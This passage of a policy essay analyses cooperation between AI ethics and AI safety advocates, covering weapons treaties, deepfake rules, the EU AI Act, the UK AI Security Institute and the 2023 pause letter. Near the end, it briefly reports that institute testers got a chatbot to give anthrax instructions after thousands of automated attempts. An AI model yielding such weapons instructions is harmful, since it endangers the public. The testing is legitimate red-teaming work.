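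Campaigners also turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority but cannot make binding law. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons won 152 votes in December 2023, and the next won 166 a year later, with 3 against and 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The 2024 resolution opened a new forum for talks, and 96 states came to a meeting in May 2025. Another resolution passed in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia had voted against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that Burundi, Israel and the United States joined them in 2025 and that China abstained.

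Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons in September 2026. In October, 163 states supported a call in the General Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate an instrument. The weapons convention then held its five-yearly review conference in Geneva, where Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on rules. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

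The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president told reporters that members agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The experts have two years for this work and will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Since 2023, the members have moved from discussing the elements of an instrument to drafting one. In the meantime, the general laws of war apply to these weapons, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

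Advocates with different fears have asked for much the same treaty for years, and more than 160 governments now support negotiations. That counts in favour of cooperation. But a few military powers still withhold their consent, and agreement among campaigners gives them little reason to change their minds.

The allies may disagree about the next step. Stop Killer Robots has urged states to start negotiations with whoever is willing. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines came about this way, outside the convention and without the United States, Russia or China. Such a treaty would still protect some people and stigmatize the weapons, which matters to an ethics advocate. But a safety advocate whose main fear is an arms race would see much less benefit in a treaty without the countries that are racing, and she may prefer a weaker text that they would sign.

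The groups also care about different weapons. A sentry gun that uses face recognition to shoot members of an ethnic minority is the worst case for an ethics advocate, though it doesn't threaten human survival. A swarm of drones that targets only another country's mobile nuclear missiles may kill very few people, and a ban on weapons that target people might not cover it. But a government that expects to lose its missiles to the swarm has a reason to fire them first, a danger the missile treaty of 1972 was meant to reduce. A convention on conventional weapons does not cover nuclear ones. In December 2025 the General Assembly separately demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and the United Nations lists France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the opponents.

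The two sides also differ morally. If tests showed that an armed drone spared civilians more reliably than soldiers do, a safety advocate who worried about unpredictable machines would lose her reason for a ban. Stop Killer Robots would still object, because it holds that letting software sort people into targets degrades them, however accurate the software is. It calls this "digital dehumanisation".

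### The integrity of public debate

Safety advocates who back a rule against fake accounts want to protect what Stix and Maas call "epistemic security", roughly a society's ability to find out what is true and act on it. Ethics advocates want fair elections, and they also object to people using image generators to make fake sexual pictures, mostly of women. The victims include schoolgirls whose classmates made the pictures as a joke. This second concern has done more to change the law than the concern about elections.

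Both groups could support a rule that requires companies to make their AI generators mark their output in a way software can detect, and requires anyone who publishes a realistic fake of a person or event to disclose that it is fake. The AI Act contains both duties. It also requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and requires publishers to disclose that AI wrote a text on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

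These transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026, though a 2026 amendment gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the detectable marks. China has required both visible labels and hidden ones in the file since September 2025. American law leaves less room for such rules because the Constitution protects much false speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two Californian laws against deceptive election deepfakes, one of them on free-speech grounds.

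Labels have weaknesses that should trouble both groups. Users of an early release of Stable Diffusion could turn off its invisible watermark by deleting a line of code, so a rule requiring watermarks would constrain honest users more than dishonest ones, especially when the weights are open. Labeling some content may also lead people to trust unlabeled content too much. In experiments that Gordon Pennycook and colleagues published in 2020, putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings.

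Labeling a fake sexual image as AI-generated does not protect the woman it depicts, because it can humiliate her even if nobody believes it is real. The remedy therefore has to be a ban or a duty to remove the image. The US Take It Down Act, enacted in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including ones made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request.

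The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not ban AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or sexual images of children. Around the new year, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and some children in photographs on a large scale. Parliament and the member states then added the ban. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amended law was in force and that the ban would apply from 2 December.

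The ban on fake nudes illustrates a remark by Stix and Maas that sudden scandals shape AI policy as much as long planning does. It fits their proposal rather poorly, though, because it needed no long-term reason. Safety advocates may support it out of ordinary decency, or because it sets the precedent that developers are responsible for what their models make, but nobody had to recruit them. The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, to December 2027 at the earliest, so ethics advocates gained the ban but had to wait longer for protection against discrimination.

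The two groups' reasons lead to different conclusions about anonymity. A safety advocate who wants to stop large numbers of fake accounts may conclude that platforms should check every user's identity. An ethics advocate will think of people who can speak only anonymously, such as a gay teenager in a hostile country or a worker reporting her employer. The reasons also lead to different conclusions about honest persuasion. A chatbot that announces itself as a machine and then talks a million people into a new opinion has obeyed the labelling rule. That may satisfy an ethics advocate, unless the chatbot targets people who are easy to exploit. It does little to address the concern of a safety advocate who fears that a few systems will come to shape what most people think.

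### Manipulation, surveillance and locked-in values

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in January 2020 because face-recognition software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Ethics advocates cite cases like his and also object to software that monitors workers' moods or adjusts what users see to steer what they buy. Stix and Maas group all of this under headings such as "perception control". They argue that the same tools should worry people who think about the distant future, because of what they call value lock-in.

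The worry is that somebody will use technology to keep one set of values in force indefinitely. Tyrannies have ended so far because rulers died, soldiers refused orders or citizens organized in secret. A government with software that identified every dissident before they could organize, and with machines for police and soldiers, would no longer face the last two dangers, and it might train its machines to continue its policies after the ruler's death. The philosopher William MacAskill developed the argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Present values are probably mistaken in ways that people cannot yet see, as those of earlier centuries were, so even a well-meaning generation could do lasting damage by making its own permanent.

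The two groups could therefore agree on a rule that forbids the state from scoring its citizens or tracking their faces in public. Much of this is already law. The AI Act prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, and the exploitation of people vulnerable because of age, disability or poverty. It also prohibits social scoring, scraping face pictures from the internet for recognition databases, and software that reads emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live face recognition in public places except in listed cases, such as searching for a missing person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. These prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover.

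The proposal for this ban predates the paper, although the European Commission published its draft three months after the paper appeared. The expert group that Stix coordinated had recommended in June 2019 that governments prohibit the mass scoring of individuals. The group's members included a digital-rights campaigner and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre that Maas later joined. People with quite different priorities had thus endorsed a concrete ban before anyone called it an incompletely theorized agreement. Reaching agreement took some effort, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, another member, complained that industry representatives had made the group remove the words "red lines" from its ethics guidelines a few months earlier.

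In later lobbying, digital-rights groups campaigned against face recognition in public places under the name Reclaim Your Face. The European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live recognition in June 2023, but national governments later restored the exceptions. Meanwhile, the Future of Life Institute argued in a paper by Risto Uuk that the draft's prohibition of "subliminal" techniques was too narrow to stop AI manipulation, and the final text is wider. The two campaigns worked on different clauses of the same article, so they did not need to agree with each other.

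The prohibitions fit the ethics advocate's reason better than the safety advocate's. They address cases like Williams's arrest, although the police may still search recorded footage under other conditions. They mostly do not restrain a government that might lock in its values, because the Act does not apply to military or national security uses, and such a government is unlikely to hold power in the European Union. A safety advocate can reply that the Act keeps the tools from becoming ordinary in at least some rich countries, which would make them harder to misuse later. This is plausible, but nobody can check it for decades.

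Some safety arguments favour surveillance, which creates a more serious conflict. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what a civilization should do if it discovered a technology that let a small group, or even one person, cause mass destruction. He concluded that it might need to watch everyone all the time, and imagined citizens wearing devices with cameras and microphones around their necks. He presented this as a thought experiment about an extreme case and acknowledged the danger of tyranny. AI companies already use a milder form of surveillance when they scan users' conversations for signs that somebody is trying to make a biological weapon, and some safety advocates want cloud providers to report customers who train very large models. Ethics advocates who have spent years fighting suspicionless monitoring will not be reassured by its new purpose.

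Lock-in can also divide the groups over values they share. A human rights campaigner wants a few principles, such as the ban on slavery, to be protected from any later majority. Someone who takes MacAskill's argument seriously has to ask whether making even these permanent is wise, or at least explain how they differ from the convictions that earlier generations would have made permanent. Both can vote to prohibit social scoring, but they might vote differently on which moral principles developers should build into a system that will advise governments for fifty years.

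### Research for both groups and the four benefits

Stix and Maas also proposed research that would help both groups whatever they campaigned for. They wanted to know how an issue gets onto a government's agenda, when companies capture the bodies that regulate them, and whether codes of ethics change what programmers do. Some evidence already suggested that codes have little effect. In 2018, Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave software developers and students a set of ethical dilemmas, and those told to consider their profession's code answered no differently from the rest.

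Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019) examined whether public criticism of a biased product makes the company fix it. In 2018, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and found that the programs misidentified the sex of darker-skinned women between about 21% and 35% of the time. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, the error rate for these women had fallen to about 1.5% for Microsoft, 4% for Megvii and 17% for IBM. It was 31% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos, two companies that the first audit had not named.

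That is good but limited evidence that naming companies worked. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so the comparison is not evidence that they had failed to improve, and three companies are a small sample. The companies could also improve a lot just by using more varied training pictures, so the result may not hold for a company that would have to delay its best product. The Future of Life Institute has similarly published grades for AI companies' safety practices since December 2024, but it is hard to tell what the grades change without ungraded companies for comparison. Some ethics advocates stopped asking for better products and asked for bans, because software that recognizes darker faces better is fairer but also more useful to a police force that wants to follow black people around a city.

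For joint work in these areas, Stix and Maas claimed four benefits:

- The public would be less confused.
- Policymakers would receive integrated proposals from an epistemic community.
- The rules would last longer, because they would neither assume that AI advances nor become useless if it did.
- Policy would cope better with AI's habit of turning up in many fields at once.

Nobody seems to have measured public confusion. The closest thing to an integrated proposal is the formula of banning some autonomous weapons and limiting the others. The campaigners, the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General have all adopted it, and most governments now recognize it. It has influenced the text of the negotiations but not Russia or the United States.

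The evidence on longer-lasting rules is the most encouraging. Like California's law on automated accounts, the weapons proposals and the labelling duties apply whatever software is involved. The AI Act's rules for the most powerful models have held up less well, because they presume that a model poses a systemic risk based on the amount of computing power used to train it, and developers keep finding ways to make more capable models with the same amount.

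The law has done little about problems that cross fields. Stix and Maas observe that content moderation, health care and the military often face similar difficulties. Human control is one example. A doctor who approves a program's diagnoses and an officer who approves its targets may both have only a few seconds for each one, and both will tend to accept the program's answer. But the AI Act leaves out military systems, and the weapons convention deals only with weapons. If hospitals learn how many cases a person can really check in an hour, someone will have to take that finding to the weapons talks in Geneva.

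## How agreement breaks down when a policy is applied

Supporters of a joint policy often don't find out how much they agreed on until officials start to apply it. Stix and Maas concede that an incompletely theorized agreement can be brittle, because nobody knows its limits. It can also end a useful discussion too early, or be too vague to act on. They illustrate these problems only briefly.

### Brittleness and early closure

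Suppose a law requires companies to keep a year's records of what people ask their chatbots. An ethics advocate supports it so that a woman turned away by a letting agency's chatbot can show that it treated white applicants better. A safety advocate supports it so that investigators can trace someone who has been asking how to grow a dangerous virus. Two years later, the police ask to search the records for the organizers of an unlawful protest. The ethics advocate is appalled. The safety advocate is only uneasy, because she always expected the police to read the records. Neither has broken the agreement. They had never discussed protests because the bill gave each of them what she wanted without their having to.

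Stix and Maas think the risk of agreement breaking down depends on how much one expects AI and its effects to change. If AI did not change, officials would seldom meet a case that the policy's supporters had not imagined. Advocates cannot easily identify the limits of their agreement in advance, because that would mean comparing their reasons, which they had agreed not to discuss.

A quick agreement on policy X can keep the groups from finding a policy Y that both would prefer. This early closure becomes likely once X is law, because officials tend to treat the subject as finished and move on. The groups may also avoid reopening the law, because the companies that lost the first time would join in and try to weaken it. Stix and Maas argue for haste on the grounds that ways of framing AI policy are about to become fixed. If so, the framing that comes with X will become fixed too, which makes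 the problem worse.

Whether to wait for Y depends on whether X can still pass if the talks fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that X does 6 units of good a year, Y does 10, and adopting X now rules out Y. Over ten years, X yields 60 units. If the groups talk for two years and then agree on Y, they get eight years of it, or 80 units. If they can pass nothing after failed talks, waiting has the higher expected value only when the talks have a better than 75% chance of success. If they can still pass X, they get eight years of it, or 48 units, and waiting is better at any chance above 37.5%.

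It therefore matters a great deal whether the opportunity to make policy really is closing and whether legislators can later amend X into Y. If they can, adopting X first has little downside.

### Why vagueness is the worst outcome

Groups set their deeper disagreement aside so that they can agree on a policy. If they agree only on a mid-level principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", they have stopped arguing without getting a policy. Stix and Maas call this "a worst-of-both-worlds scenario".

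Companies, governments and professional bodies issued dozens of AI ethics codes in the late 2010s. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 of these codes and found that they were converging on a few principles, including transparency, fairness and responsibility. No principle appeared in all 84, and the codes differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered and who had to follow it. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued the same year that such principles could not do for AI what medical ethics does for doctors. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and can lose their licences, whereas AI developers have no such common aim and face few penalties.

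People who agree on a principle can still disagree about what it requires, as happened with COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among people in one Florida county who did not go on to reoffend, the program had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of white defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides thought the program should be fair, but researchers then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be fair in both senses. A code that calls for "fair" software allows either sense, and the choice between them can affect who goes to jail.

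Vague principles have sometimes become law, though. In 2019, the European expert group that Stix coordinated published ethics guidelines that called for human oversight, good data governance and transparency, and the AI Act later made all three legal duties for high-risk systems. That took five years and a legislature that could force a decision on the details, and ethics and safety advocates cannot count on a legislature doing the same for them.

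### A certification scheme with 100 test-days

Stix and Maas give a "certification scheme for AI products with safety tests X, Y, Z" as an example of a concrete policy. It is much more definite than a call for responsible development, but it still leaves a good deal open.

Suppose a law creates such a scheme, with one test for discrimination, one for ways to misuse the product, and one for signs that people could lose control of it. The regulator has enough staff for 100 test-days a year. Ethics advocates want 70 days for discrimination, 20 for misuse and 10 for loss of control, while safety advocates want 10, 40 and 50. Both groups campaigned for the law and agree with all of its wording, but it doesn't specify how to divide the days. In Sunstein's terms, their agreement is incompletely specified, and the regulator will decide the split.

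The possible splits can be compared by giving each group one point for every test-day, up to the number it wanted for that test. If the regulator assigns 40 days to discrimination, 30 to misuse and 30 to loss of control, ethics advocates score 40, 20 and 10 on those tests and safety advocates score 10, 30 and 30, so each group totals 70.

| Days for discrimination / misuse / loss of control | Points for ethics advocates | Points for safety advocates |
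|---|---|---|
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 100 | 40 |
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 / 35 / 45 | 50 | 90 |
| 10 / 40 / 50 | 40 | 100 |

For any split between the two groups' wishes, each group's points depend only on *d*, the number of days for discrimination. Ethics advocates get *d* + 30 points and safety advocates get 110 − *d*.

Each group will stay in the coalition as long as the scheme is worth more to it than its fallback, meaning what it could get by putting the same effort elsewhere. Suppose ethics advocates could win a separate audit law worth 55 points to them, and safety advocates could get 50 points by working directly with companies. Ethics advocates then stay if *d* is more than 25, and safety advocates stay if it is less than 60. The regulator can keep both groups by choosing any *d* between 25 and 60, without knowing anything about their theories.

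Suppose an equality agency offers ethics advocates their own testing programme, which raises their fallback from 55 to 75 points. They get only 70 under the 40/30/30 split, so they leave, even though the law, the split and the safety advocates' views haven't changed. The regulator could bring them back by allocating 46 days to discrimination, and safety advocates would still get 64 points, well above their fallback of 50. A split that both groups would accept exists as long as their fallbacks add up to less than 140. But the regulator may not know the fallbacks, and each group has a reason to exaggerate its own.

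The points are crude, and real groups also stay in coalitions out of loyalty or to protect their reputation. The calculation leaves out timing, which matters more. A group that leaves before the vote can sink the bill, but once the bill passes, the law stands without the group's support, and ministers may think they have already dealt with discrimination. The ethics advocates' fallback might then be 20 points instead of 55. If the regulator drops the discrimination test and moves its days to the other two tests, the advocates still get 30 points, so they are better off keeping quiet about a scheme that now does almost nothing they campaigned for.

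### The UK's AI Safety Institute

Both ethics and safety advocates could find their concerns in the remit of the UK's AI Safety Institute, though no coalition of campaigners had negotiated it. The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out four areas for early testing of advanced models: how a model could help criminals and weapon-makers, its effects on society, the strength of its safeguards, and the danger that people might lose control of it. The effects on society included biased outputs and "systemic discrimination". The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

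Officials used the word "safety" just as broadly. According to the UK Parliament transcript, a committee chair asked Matt Clifford, who had helped organize the government's AI safety summit, whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk, and he said he thought it was. When the institute explained how it evaluated models, it published two case studies, one on misuse and one on bias, according to the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *AI Safety Institute Approach to Evaluations*.

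The government did not reserve a share of the budget or staff for any of the four areas. The founding paper allowed the institute to "adjust its activities" within its mission, which was to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI. That mission suits tests for new and dangerous abilities better than tests for discrimination, because discrimination rarely surprises the people who study it.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI. In the same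 announcement, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

Ten days later, in the written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is hard to reconcile with the founding paper. It may still describe how the staff had spent most of their time, because the remit did not specify how much work each area should get and so allowed almost any division of work. Outsiders had no figures with which to check the claim.

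Kyle also gave a reason in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, saying that the institute's staff were scientists and not politicians, and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". The dispute over COMPAS gives his reason some support, since no experiment can determine which sense of fairness a court should prefer. But a laboratory can report how a model treats different groups and leave others to decide whether that is discrimination. The government also made a political judgement when it decided that weapons are more serious than discrimination.

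The government continued to work on bias. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, Kyle (2025) pointed to his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on bias and discrimination, and to its work on checking AI products. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, was "deeply concerned" and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The founding paper had named his institute among those whose work the new tests would build on. He also told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to be signalling that bias was no longer a priority. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected for a different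 reason, warning that the companies' most advanced models carry significant risks when defence and security agencies use them.

Safety advocates kept most of what they cared about. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. None is named for bias, although discrimination could conceivably come up under societal resilience. The institute chooses its areas partly by whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm and threaten national security. A lending program that treats one group slightly worse will seldom meet that test, however many people it affects.

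Funding has followed the new priorities. The AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year, and the government announced a further £120 million in October 2026, citing cyber, biological and emerging AI threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four of the institute's experts getting a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax after thousands of automated attempts.

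Vagueness explains this breakdown better than brittleness does. A minister who belonged to neither group changed the institute's priorities, and the founding paper was vague enough to allow this. The institute was part of his department and had no statute of its own, so he only had to announce the change. The two groups had not turned against each other over an unforeseen case, as they would have if the agreement had been brittle.

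### Discrimination in the European code of practice

In the European Union, the same question arose under a binding law. The AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These are risks specific to the models' high-impact capabilities that can spread widely and significantly affect the European market, either because many people use the models or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as one example. Legislators left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

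The first draft of the code, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. In the third draft, in March 2025, the experts kept four risks that every signatory had to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They moved discrimination to a list of further risks that companies might consider. Several politicians who had negotiated the Act protested that risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become optional. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organization that wanted the code to cover threats to reliable information, left the talks.

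Both sides could appeal to the Act. One could argue that the code should concentrate on dangers that only very capable models create, because simple hiring software discriminates too and other parts of the Act already deal with it. The other could reply that thousands of businesses may build products on one general-purpose model, so a bias in it can appear in all of those products at once and reach further than a bias in any single hiring program. The Act's definition includes both capability and spread but no rule for weighing them. Its drafters could agree on the definition because it left that question for later.

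The final code, published in July 2025, is a compromise. Signatories must always assess the four risks. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and assess any they identify. Discrimination is therefore back in the code, but each company first judges whether its own model poses that risk. The equivalent in the certification scheme would be a regulator that requires the tests for misuse and loss of control but lets the developer decide whether it needs the test for discrimination.

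The result fits the concerns of safety advocates much better than those of ethics advocates, as it did in Britain, but it was not a victory of one group over the other. Companies wanted a shorter and lighter code, and manipulation, which stayed on the mandatory list, worries both groups. European campaigners recovered more than British ones because they saw the change in a public draft four months before the code was final, and because they could cite a statute that mentions fundamental rights. The British critics learned of the change when the minister announced it, and could cite only an earlier government's policy paper.

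### What drafters can do about it

**Precise terms** would have helped most in Britain. A statute requiring the institute to test for discriminatory outputs and publish the results would have obliged Kyle to go back to Parliament. The groups have to argue about what counts as discrimination before they can write such a clause. They can keep that argument short by working through cases instead of definitions, though this only helps with cases that somebody thinks of. If the supporters of the law on chatbot records had each written down answers to ten likely requests, including one from the police about a protest, they would have found their disagreement in an afternoon.

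Fixed shares directly address the dispute over test-days. With fallbacks of 55 and 50, a clause guaranteeing at least 30 days for discrimination and at least 50 for the other two tests together would keep both groups in, whatever the regulator did with the remaining 20. Exact shares are riskier than minimums because they leave the regulator less able to respond to new evidence. Kyle's letter to Onwurah, for example, reports a clear upward trend over 18 months in the AI abilities most relevant to national security. Drafters should also set the minimums as percentages, because if the regulator grows from 100 to 300 test-days, 30 days for discrimination would fall from 30% of its work to 10%. Officials could still meet the minimums with easy tests, so the clause should require someone outside the regulator to check what the testing produced.

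A review date is the natural remedy for early closure. If a law setting up policy X requires the legislature to reconsider it after three years, the groups have an occasion to propose Y and a reason to keep talking until then. But a review also lets whoever is in office at the time decide what happens to the policy. In the United States, the Biden administration launched a consortium on AI safety with about 200 partners in 2024. In 2026 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the consortium's name and shifted its focus to innovation and adoption, as The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) reports. It did so without a review clause, which would have made the change easier. Groups that expect a hostile government should prefer a rule that stays in force until somebody repeals it.

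Exit clauses are the weakest of these remedies if they only let a disappointed group withdraw its name. By then the law has passed, and officials expect the losing side to complain. The objections to the British change came mostly from organizations that cared about bias or misinformation, so the minister could have predicted most of them. A promise by each group to defend the other's share would be more effective. If ethics and safety advocates had agreed in 2023 to publicly oppose any cut to either side's tests, a protest from people who stood to gain from the cut would have been much harder to dismiss.

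Safety advocates would be tempted to break a promise to defend the old split. In the invented scheme, cutting discrimination testing from 40 days to 20 raises their score from 70 to 90. They have a reason to keep the promise only if they expect to need ethics advocates again, for instance when a later minister decides that loss of control is too speculative to test for.

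## Why some advocates refuse to join

Two groups must be willing to work together before they can promise to defend each other's share of a policy, and many advocates are not. Some object to the method because they think an agreement that omits its supporters' reasons hides something important. Others object to the partners and would not trust them whatever the text said. Careful drafting can meet many of the objections to the method, but it does much less for people who distrust their partners.

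### The 2023 pause letter

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Prominent ethics and safety advocates refused. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligent machines for two decades, wrote in *Time* on 29 March that he had not signed because the institute was asking for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt.

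Two days later Timnit Gebru and her co-authors objected from the opposite direction. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Their statement appeared on the website of DAIR (2023), a research institute that Gebru had founded. They agreed with several of the recommendations, including watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic media, which they had themselves proposed in 2021. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and that the institute behind the letter had ignored harms already under way. They named the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

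Both sides wanted at least one policy, watermarking, each for its own reasons. But nobody could endorse it without signing the whole letter, which opened with questions about nonhuman minds that might replace people. A separate text on watermarking would have avoided this problem, and to that extent the dispute supports Stix and Maas's method.

Some signatories had in effect ignored the letter's opening. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signatories for *Why They're Worried*, a university course paper that has not been peer reviewed, and found that many did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. These signatories supported the request without agreeing on the theory behind it.

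The next public statement, in May 2023, was a single sentence without a long preamble. It began "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it along with more than 350 others (Goudarzi, 2023). A commenter on the EA Forum discussion *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs Top Academics* thought that such a simple statement made a broad coalition easier. It did, but the sentence proposed no measures, so company heads could sign it without accepting any limit on their companies. It was a mid-level principle that addressed only the safety advocates' main concern.

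### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts

Gebru and her co-authors called it "dangerous to distract ourselves" with a fantasy of utopia or apocalypse. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies to that editorial by arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to keep talking about extinction, but it does not address the complaint that such talk takes attention away from people at risk from AI today.

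The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms has several steps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines separately. For example, the talk is supposed to increase hype and investment, and the hype to draw attention away from present harms. Each step may fail. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it may have caused the talk of extinction too. Even if the talk did attract money, the money would not necessarily distract anyone from bias. The article concedes that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

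*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments on whether such narratives change what people worry about. The samples, balanced for gender and political ideology, were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split equally between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with opening sentences, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much each would matter.

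Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not reliably lower their ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms. It raised those ratings by 0.18 points in the February study and 0.12 in the June study, though the June increase was not significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

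One result does favour the distraction argument. In the May study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The larger June study found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which chance could easily explain.

Reading a few headlines about extinction probably does not make people care less about bias. But the participants read them once and answered immediately, whereas news coverage continues for years. They could also rate every risk highly, so their answers cannot show which risk they would deal with first. Limited budgets and legislative time force that choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accordingly treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that leaves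 open the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It pairs them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

At least one well-known critic, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, has withdrawn the distraction argument, even for policy. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his explanation of why he said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought distraction had affected neither individuals' opinions nor coalitions' influence on policy. He said the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other since President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "despite their general unwillingness to work together".

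The order supports Narayanan's view, since it required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests and also told agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms. The British AI Safety Institute's later decision to drop bias from its work is evidence against it. Two cases cannot settle the matter, but grant records and committee agendas from before and after 2023 could show whether work on present harms shrank as work on catastrophe grew, or whether both grew. Narayanan's view is also a problem for Stix and Maas, because if the groups help each other without cooperating, they have less reason to negotiate.

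Some researchers answer the distraction argument by connecting the two concerns. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present systems can worsen other threats to humanity, for instance through their social and political effects. A safety advocate who accepts this has a reason to work on present harms. An ethics advocate may still dislike that reason, because on this argument alone a wrongful arrest matters for what it might lead to, not for the harm to the person arrested. Stix and Maas can answer that she can accept a safety advocate's support for a policy without accepting his reason for it.

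### Lending legitimacy to the other side

Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, objected to the letter's backers as well as its content. She told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". The joint reply called longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, "a dangerous ideology".

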